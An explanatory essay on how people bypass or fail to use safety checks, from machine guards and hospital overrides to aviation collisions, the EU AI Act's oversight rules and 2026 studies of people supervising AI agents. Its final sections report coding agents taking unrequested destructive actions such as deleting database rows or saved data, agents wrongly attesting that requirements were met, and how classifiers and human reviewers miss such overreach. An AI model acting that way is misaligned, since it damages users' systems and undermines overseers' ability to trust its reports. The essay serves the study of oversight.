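The next attempt was a hook to stop agents from submitting changes without a permit. It had to be installed separately on each working copy of the code, and nothing forced agents to install it. Meiklejohn added an installer to make this easier, but later concluded that an agent hurrying to finish a task would not stop for a setup step that didn't help with the task. In all, Meiklejohn counted nine times that agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit.

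One of the repairs had the opposite fault and blocked every submission, including those from the agent that had just installed it. Each attempt to submit made the hook rewrite an evidence file, and the hook then rejected the submission because a file had changed.

Meiklejohn compares the optional hook to a height-limit sign at a car park, and a working guard to the steel bar that an overheight vehicle would hit. The account covers one project and does not give the total number of changes, so the rate at which agents skipped the check is unknown. But it shows that a designer has to ask who switches a check on as well as who may waive it, although a check that runs on the central server does not need to be installed. The same question applies to the permission prompts that users of coding agents can switch off.

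### Removing the reason for the bypass

*Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German body that works on safety in technical standards, lists three measures for manufacturers in order of priority. They should first give operators as little reason as possible to defeat a guard, then make defeating it harder, for instance with coded switches, and finally have the machine's control system check for signs that someone has defeated it. For example, the system might detect that a guard has registered as closed all day even though someone must have changed the machine's tools. The order matters because a mechanic who has to see a jam still has a reason to defeat the guard, even if the switch is harder to bypass.

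The usual way to remove the reason for bypassing a guard is to provide a safe mode for setting up and fault-finding, in which the machine runs with its guard open but with restricted performance, such as a low speed. The designer accepts a small, controlled hazard so that operators don't improvise and create a large one. The manufacturer has to pay for this mode and find out in advance what jobs people will do on the machine. Procter recommends asking the operators, and suggests better windows, lighting and cameras so that people have less need to open the guard.

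A maintenance team without such a mode may improvise one. *Bypassed interlock leads to prosecution* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2015) reports that engineers at a British paper-products firm used interlock keys to override the guards when looking for faults, with the firm's knowledge. One engineer injured several fingers while trying to get a better look at a wrapping problem.

KAN found that people defeat guards even on machines that have a safe mode, usually because the mode restricts their view or slows the work too much. In a British prosecution described by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, a company was running a machine tool without the interlocking guards that would have held it to 50 revolutions a minute, too slow to fling out pieces of metal. If a safe mode is so slow that nobody uses it, the original problem remains and the designer has added an expense.

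Designers also need to know how often a check stops safe work, since every false stop gives someone a reason to bypass it. Few people report these stops unprompted, and the London menu shows that a compulsory reason may reveal little. It is better to have the machine log each stop and to send someone to look at a sample. Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital group that traced some of its overrides to failing batteries and replaced the batteries in every machine, which made the check less annoying without weakening it.

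Management can also affect how often staff scan medicines. On one London ward, a senior nurse ran a campaign that recognised the staff who scanned most and tried to resolve complaints about the system. Scanning rose from under 20% to over 55% on that ward while it fell on the other four. This evidence comes from only one ward, and the improvement may not last without the campaign, which was still running when the study ended.

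### Emergency routes

Some blocked work cannot wait, as the delayed treatments in the Philadelphia trial showed. Designers can provide an emergency route, often called "break the glass" after the covers on fire alarms. A good one leaves a record, expires automatically and leads to a review. *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, from the online health record company Patients Know Best, describes an example. A clinician outside the patient's team can open the record by declaring an emergency. The access ends when the clinician logs out, a privacy officer receives a report, and registered patients get an email.

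An override route is useful only while people use it rarely. In March 2006, security researchers examined a group of hospitals in central Norway where staff could temporarily extend their own access to patient records. In one month, about 43% of the 12,258 users used this exception, more than 295,000 times in total, and opened about 54% of the 99,352 patients' records through it. Every use was logged, but reviewing a month's entries at one minute each would have occupied about 30 people full time, and a minute is not long enough to judge whether a doctor had good reason to read a file.

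An emergency route can also become a normal way to get medicines. American hospitals keep many drugs in locked cabinets that normally release them only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but an override lets a nurse take a drug immediately. In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, was looking for the sedative Versed. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*, the cabinet did not offer it, so she used the override, which opened a much larger range of drugs, and searched for "VE". The cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Vaught gave it to the patient, who stopped breathing and later died.

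Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and treated the override as a reckless act. Vaught told the nursing board that staff used overrides every day, and that the hospital had told them to because a new records system was delaying the cabinets. WABE's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* reports her estimate that this patient's care alone had taken at least 20 overrides in three days. Vaught had an obvious interest in saying so, but a nurse educator from the hospital also testified that overrides were common because of delays, according to Advisory Board (2022). If they were right, the override could hardly have warned her that this request was unusual.

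A later safety document from the hospital (VUMC) calls for tracking the number of cabinet overrides and limiting them to urgent cases or direct supervision. It lists the benchmark as "undefined, keep as low as possible". That is a sensible aim, but without an expected number of emergencies, it is hard to tell when overrides have become routine. A hospital could estimate that number from how often its patients need a drug before a pharmacist can review the order, and investigate any ward whose overrides far exceed it.

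An emergency route can also include a small check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, recommended in 2019 that nurses using a cabinet override should have to type at least five letters of the drug's name, American Nurse reports. Five letters of "Versed" would not have brought up vecuronium, and typing three more letters takes about a second. Requiring the emergency route for fewer things also helps keep its use exceptional. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, advises hospitals against putting a break-the-glass step on every employee's medical record and suggests reserving it for employees who have asked for it.

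### Comparing checks as people use them

The earlier worked example assumed that nobody bypassed the strict rule, which allows no overrides. Suppose instead that people bypass it on a fixed share of operations, chosen at random, and that those operations go ahead whether or not they are hazardous. The table again counts a missed hazard as equal to 100 false stops, the case in which the strict rule looked best.

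| Rule | Hazards that go ahead | False stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, never bypassed | 5 | 495 | 995 |
| No override, bypassed on 6% of operations | 11 | 465 | 1,535 |
| No override, bypassed on 37% of operations | 40 | 312 | 4,327 |
| Override when confident, operators with good judgement | 14–15 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Override when confident, operators with poor judgement | 81 | 50 | 8,150 |

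The strict rule outperforms operators with good judgement until people bypass it on about 6% of operations, and operators with poor judgement until people bypass it on nearly 80%. So a check that people sometimes bypass can still be worth having, depending on what would replace it.

The 37% in the table is borrowed from the German survey for illustration. The survey estimated the share of devices that people had defeated, which differs from the share of operations that went unprotected because most of those devices were defeated only temporarily. But the example also assumes that bypasses happen at random, which makes the strict rule look safer than it is. People defeat guards mainly while fault-finding and setting up, when their hands are likely to be closest to the moving parts, so a small share of unprotected operations could include a large share of the hazardous ones.

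Some studies measure a check as people use it. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* describes six wards of a Dutch university hospital between 2018 and 2020. Observers found errors in 19.5% of doses before the hospital introduced bar-code scanning together with automated packaging of single doses, and in 15.8% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the packaging may account for some of the fall. But the 15.8% reflects the effect of any scans the nurses skipped, so it is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system than the error rate the system could achieve if everyone scanned every dose.

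## When a person and an automated system disagree

At a locked drug cabinet or a guarded press, the equipment enforces the check and a person wants to get past it. When an automated system does the work, such as flying an aircraft or recommending who should stay in jail, the check is often a person who can overrule it. The override is then the safeguard, so making it harder to use could reduce protection. The designer has to decide how much evidence the person and the system each need to prevail over the other.

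### Stopping on suspicion

One answer is an asymmetric rule, under which anyone may stop the work on a suspicion but nobody may continue or restart it without evidence. This fits the finding that dermatologists' doubt changed the estimated risk more than their confidence did. It also follows from the costs. Stopping does less expected harm than going on when

chance of a hazard ÷ chance of no hazard > cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a missed hazard

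If a missed hazard is as bad as 20 false stops, stopping is the better choice once the chance of a hazard exceeds 1 in 21. If it is as bad as 100 false stops, the threshold is 1 in 101, so someone who only suspects a hazard and puts the chance at 1 in 50 should still stop.

The same threshold applies to restarting. In the earlier worked example, 28% of the alarms that left operators unsure were genuine. Reducing that risk to below 1 in 21 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, and reducing it to below 1 in 101 takes a ratio of about 38. The operators' confidence falls far short of both. The separate test has a ratio of 19.6, so it would justify restarting at the 1 in 21 threshold but not at 1 in 101. Because the threshold is so low, a suspicion easily raises the risk above it, and only strong evidence brings the risk back down.

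This reasoning assumes that a wrong stop does much less harm than a missed hazard. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%, and a suspicion no longer justifies stopping. A factory press is safe once it stops, but an airliner has to keep flying. "If in doubt, stop" doesn't help a crew on a collision course, because climbing, descending and staying level could each kill everyone on board.

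### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency, the controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the on-screen conflict warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

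Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals. It first announces "traffic". If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend that the pilots carry out by hand. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The BFU reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders, radio and radar.

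| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev, which is starting to descend, and "descend" in the Boeing, whose captain complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
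| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either aircraft's TCAS advisory, then repeated the instruction to descend, which ended the discussion. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

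The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and still collided with the Tupolev. If they had ignored it and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet beneath them. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. A rule about which source takes precedence is therefore useful even before anyone has settled which is more reliable.

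TCAS did have the better evidence, though. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet when it was already down to about 35,600, and placed it to their right when it was on their left. The crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at the time of the first advisory the aircraft looked about as big as a one-euro coin ten metres away. On a dark night, with nothing to compare it to, they could not judge its height by eye.

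The advisory was also evidence of what the other crew was about to do, because if one crew received "climb", the other had very probably received "descend". The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but concluded that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

TCAS could adapt only in limited ways when a crew disobeyed it. It could reverse an advisory only if, among other conditions, the aircraft that had gone the wrong way was more than 100 feet beyond the other one. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended so closely together that they never met the conditions for a reversal.

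### Who takes precedence

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their airline's manual listed following the controller's instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. Neither pilot had ever received a real advisory or practised responding to one in a simulator.

The international rules were just as unclear. In its 1997 training guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and it reminded governments of this after the accident (ICAO, 2002). But its operating procedures also let pilots use their own judgement to resolve a conflict.

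The same problem had arisen in a near-collision over Japan on 31 January 2001. The pilot of a Boeing 747 cleared to descend ignored a TCAS advisory to climb, while the pilot of a DC-10 obeyed one to descend. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft came within about 10 metres of each other and avoided colliding only because the pilots could see each other and manoeuvred violently at the last moment. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that people on board were injured. It also explains that the advisory has to take priority over a controller's instruction because the controller may not know that TCAS has issued one and may contradict it.

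The amended rule, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew report that they are back on their clearance.

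A crew may decline an advisory from TCAS, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over TCAS, so these exceptions depend on other instruments and not on the crew's confidence. Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to disregard the advisory, because the aircraft the crew sees may not be the one that triggered it.

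ICAO kept one general escape clause, under which nothing in the procedure prevents captains from using their "best judgement and full authority". The BFU had objected that this freedom was incompatible with how TCAS works. Because of the clause, pilots can still override TCAS, but they now have to justify doing so, whereas they do not have to justify departing from a controller's instruction in order to follow TCAS.

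A bulletin by EUROCONTROL (2007), which coordinates European air traffic management, describes a case in which the rule worked as it should. A controller's instructions conflicted with the TCAS advisories, both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart in height. Near Bern in 2011, one crew followed its advisory at first but then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, according to Swiss investigators' findings that a forum user, Squawk7777 (2013), quoted from an aviation news site. These two cases do not show how often crews comply.

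### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

TCAS deserved precedence because it had better evidence than the people who might overrule it. MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, had much worse evidence. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can make them lose lift, but on each flight it relied on one sensor to measure that angle.

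On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, attributes the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to the crew. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the crew had reported a "flight control problem".

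MCAS was meant to protect the aircraft, but it acted on one sensor's reading without requiring confirmation. A sensor stuck on a high reading gives that reading whether or not the nose is too high, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The aircraft had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have shown that something was wrong. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare the sensors and not act when they disagree.

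The remaining safeguard against an unwanted MCAS command was the pilots' ability to overcome it, and Boeing's safety assessment relied on assumptions about how they would respond. The NTSB found that the crews in the two accidents had not responded as assumed. Its chairman said they had faced multiple alarms and alerts at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for simultaneous alerts. The NTSB called for better methods of validating these assumptions. The crews had the power to override MCAS, but nobody had adequately shown that a crew could do so in the conditions where it would be necessary.

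The asymmetric rule could also have prevented the Lion Air accident if it had been applied before take-off. The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. The crew's entry in the defect record was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. Grounding an aircraft does far less harm than losing one, so the unexplained control problem should have kept this one on the ground until somebody produced evidence that they had found and repaired the cause.

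Neither accident supports a general rule that people should trust or distrust automation. A crew with less than a minute to act cannot work out whether they or the automated system have better evidence. Designers and regulators have to do that beforehand and test the override as thoroughly as the system.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human override a legal requirement for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article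 14(4) also gives them two powers:

- They may decide, in any situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They may interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A person can use either power without producing evidence. The stop button therefore matches the first half of the asymmetric rule, and the requirement of a safe state addresses its main weakness. If a system cannot safely halt at any moment, its provider has to create a state in which it can.

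The override power is broader because it applies in both directions. An overseer may grant a benefits claim that the system recommends refusing, or refuse one that it recommends granting. The overseer can therefore take a harmful action that the system recommended against, with no more evidence than they would need to prevent a harmful action.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either of them can prevent action by declining to confirm the match, but a decision not to act needs no confirmation.

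The paragraph does not specify what the two people must check the match against. If both look at the same blurred image beside the system's suggested face, they may make the same mistake for the same reason, as two nurses can. EU or national law may also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do someone serious harm.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date. It will apply to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date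 must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

### Can overseers do what the law assumes?

The best-known criticism of such laws, Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), appeared before the AI Act took its final form. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies assume, without examination, that people can do this, when the evidence suggests that they cannot. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage it does.

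Overseers may also lack time. Green gave the example of Gmail's automated spam protection, where the people who review account bans have many cases and tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

An overseer who overrides wrong decisions far more often than right ones can still increase the total number of errors. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 95% of them right. An overseer overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. This corrects 300 of the 500 errors but turns 475 correct decisions into new errors, so the total rises from 500 to 675.

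If an automated system is 95% accurate and all errors are equally bad, a human overseer improves the results only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. At 99% accuracy, they must be more than 99 times as likely, so a more accurate system leaves less room for discretion.

The result changes if the overseer can only stop a decision and send it for a separate check. The same overseer then holds back 300 errors and delays 475 correct decisions. Delays usually do less harm than errors, so the overseer could improve results this way, even though overriding decisions made them worse. Green's criticism therefore applies more to the power to reverse an output than to the power to interrupt the system, at least where a safe halt is possible.

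Even a stop depends on someone becoming suspicious, and automation bias can prevent that. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance, and describes this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

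That figure is a share of the errors made with assistance, so the clinicians may still have made fewer errors overall with the tool. It does show that people who are free to override a mistaken system often do not. Article 14 addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but general awareness did little to improve clinicians' judgement in the studies described earlier.

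Defenders of Article 14 reply that it demands more than the policies Green criticised. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation might try to satisfy that rule by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which need not involve a person in every decision. Someone who monitors a system and can intervene may therefore protect people better than someone who signs off on every decision.

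*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that, besides catching mistakes, human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust a system if they know a person is involved. It also accepts that people have overseen algorithms poorly. If so, the added trust is part of what worries Green, because the public would be relying on protection it does not have.

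Requiring oversight to be "effective" answers Green's objection only if somebody can measure effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer sufficiently understands a system's limits, and expects compliance tests to be complex. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to supply the technical detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires the form of oversight for AI agents to vary with the situation, and that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents while they run can vary it this way.

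Green proposed that an agency wanting to use an algorithm should have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. This would subject the oversight itself to an evidence-requiring check, much as the NTSB wanted manufacturers to validate their assumptions about pilots.

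An agency could gather such evidence by inserting known errors into the overseers' normal work, then counting how many of those errors they catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. The arithmetic above requires both counts. Unlike a training certificate, the counts would show whether the overseers' overrides make the system's decisions better or worse.

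## People approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

In 2026, several research teams tested people who supervise AI agents by planting an error or an unrequested action in an agent's work and counting how many people caught it. Some participants approved single actions as the agent worked, and others reviewed its finished work.

### Approving commands one at a time

By default, the coding agent Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. This was a hard stop for the agent, which could not proceed without the user's consent. The user needed no evidence to click "approve", so the amount of protection depended on the user.

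Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, a second AI model that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

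Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer on a live system, although they knew they were being evaluated. These conditions are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% may be a poor estimate of what a worried engineer would catch.

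An approval in this test was almost no evidence that a command was safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they would have approved every safe one, an approval's likelihood ratio would be only 1.16 (100 ÷ 86.4). Mist in a breathing tube, as a sign that the tube is correctly placed, can have a ratio of 1.4. The classifier's clearance had a ratio of about 9, assuming that it rarely blocks safe commands.

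Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The two checks were not independent, since the testers were less likely to refuse the ones that the classifier missed.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it. Among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts, about 5% did, while the classifier's refusal rate did not change. This is usually called approval fatigue, a habit of approving without reading that grows with the number of requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through fastest from the start. But the Therac-25's operators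 described the same habit after hundreds of harmless pauses.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe to approve. Plans are also easier to judge than commands, since they describe in plain language what the agent intends to do. But people often reject a plan only because they have thought of a better approach, so the two rates measure different things. Still, the difference suggests that people read more closely when they are asked about what they want.

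Many users had also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules, such as those that let the agent run any Python program, allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. As with guards on machines, it is fair to compare a new check with the old one as people actually use it.

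Anthropic tried to compare manual approval with the classifier, using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm at the level of damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, though, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

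### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also receives none of the files or web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

The classifier decides in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and blocks when in doubt. In a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's employees, it wrongly blocked 8.5%. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but let more hazards through. Among 52 real cases the engineers had collected in which the agent overstepped, the share that got past the classifier rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. With so few cases,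 the true figure for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but treated a vague instruction as consent to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user's message is genuine but does not cover that action, much as a genuine railway tablet for one section gives no permission to enter the next.

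### Standing rules that say "ask"

If people decide badly when an agent asks for permission, they could set rules beforehand instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

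One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the person. The third group began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 54% in the group with the model's referrals and 60% in the group that decided everything. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and those who decided everything was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rule-writers and the referral group was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

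The rule-writers mostly deferred the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, the person approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" puts the decision back at the moment the rule was meant to avoid, even though it looks like a cautious middle choice. Yan also measured how people's answers changed. Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some example actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an unrequested action that later came up at a prompt, and in 24 of those cases the same person approved it. Some may have had good reasons, since an action can look more useful in context than in the abstract. But "ask" did not protect people who wanted a safeguard against their own later judgement.

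Deciding in advance also had a drawback, because the "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's goals required along with 31 unrequested ones. People writing a rule for a whole category cannot know which actions it will block, so "ask" is an understandable choice. In the private information category, every action that day was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked nothing the goals required, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules, which the system could propose after it detects a pattern. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those and still have the assistant ask about new recipients.

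Approving an unrequested action was sometimes reasonable. For example, every rule-writer whom the assistant asked let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the rule-writers approved 61% of the unrequested actions they saw at a prompt, compared with 32% and 40% in the other two groups. The experiment does not show why. Writing rules may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them. All three groups reported similarly high control over the assistant.

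The simulation had no real stakes, and 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined in a later recruitment round, without random assignment. The result was similar when Yan analyzed only the original, randomly assigned participants.

The referral group's results are a warning about a popular compromise in which software finds the risky actions and a person decides whether to allow them. The model in this study referred all seven unrequested actions, but people approved them 46% of the time.

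### Reviewing finished work

As agents take on longer tasks, approving every step becomes impractical, so people judge the result instead. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each worked on six short programming tasks in which an AI agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

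Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they caught the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. That is about as little discrimination as the French physicians showed, so a manager could not have used the ratings to decide which code needed another look.

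The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had caught its silent defect than how sure they said they were. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have led the others to catch the defect. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was also more informative than asking how sure they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of 5, on the one they caught.

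In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work. The extra checks helped only if they could reveal the defect. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge did not necessarily show this. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

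Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and they fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed it in only 2 of the other 36 cases. In five of the nine failures among the 35, the participant had the revealing result on the screen but did not understand it, and in the other four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Reviewers have to be able to interpret the evidence, and skill made a large difference. Self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

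#### After a visible failure

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success seems to have been enough to restore their trust, as an uneventful override does for an operator. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

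Showing participants their results may have helped more. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their own solutions had performed and fixed 51% in the next three. Their checks more often addressed what the task required, though they did not check more often. Practice could account for some of the gain. Their confidence stayed as high as before, so the feedback probably improved their checking without improving their judgement of how well they had checked.

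The researchers planted the defects, and participants resolved 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The overall miss rate of 61% therefore depends on which defects the researchers chose.

### Showing reviewers where to look

A better display might help if most defects escape because the reviewer never sees the evidence that reveals them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The existing interface listed everything the agent had done, which people found long and tiring to read. The researchers added a checklist of the question's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item led to the relevant screenshot or text.

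Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged 35 of 48 correctly with the old interface and 37 of 48 with the new one, too small a difference to mean much. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their average confidence in those mistakes was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one.

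With only 12 participants, these effects are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. The rise may have occurred because the researchers prepared the ticks to match the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. The tick presented the agent's attestation in a more convincing form, like the word "verified" on the Therac-25's screen.

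Another approach is to find the decisions that a person ought to check and point to the raw record of each. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can do this. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had decided alone, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model receives the record up to the objection and must identify the decision and the passages that show it.

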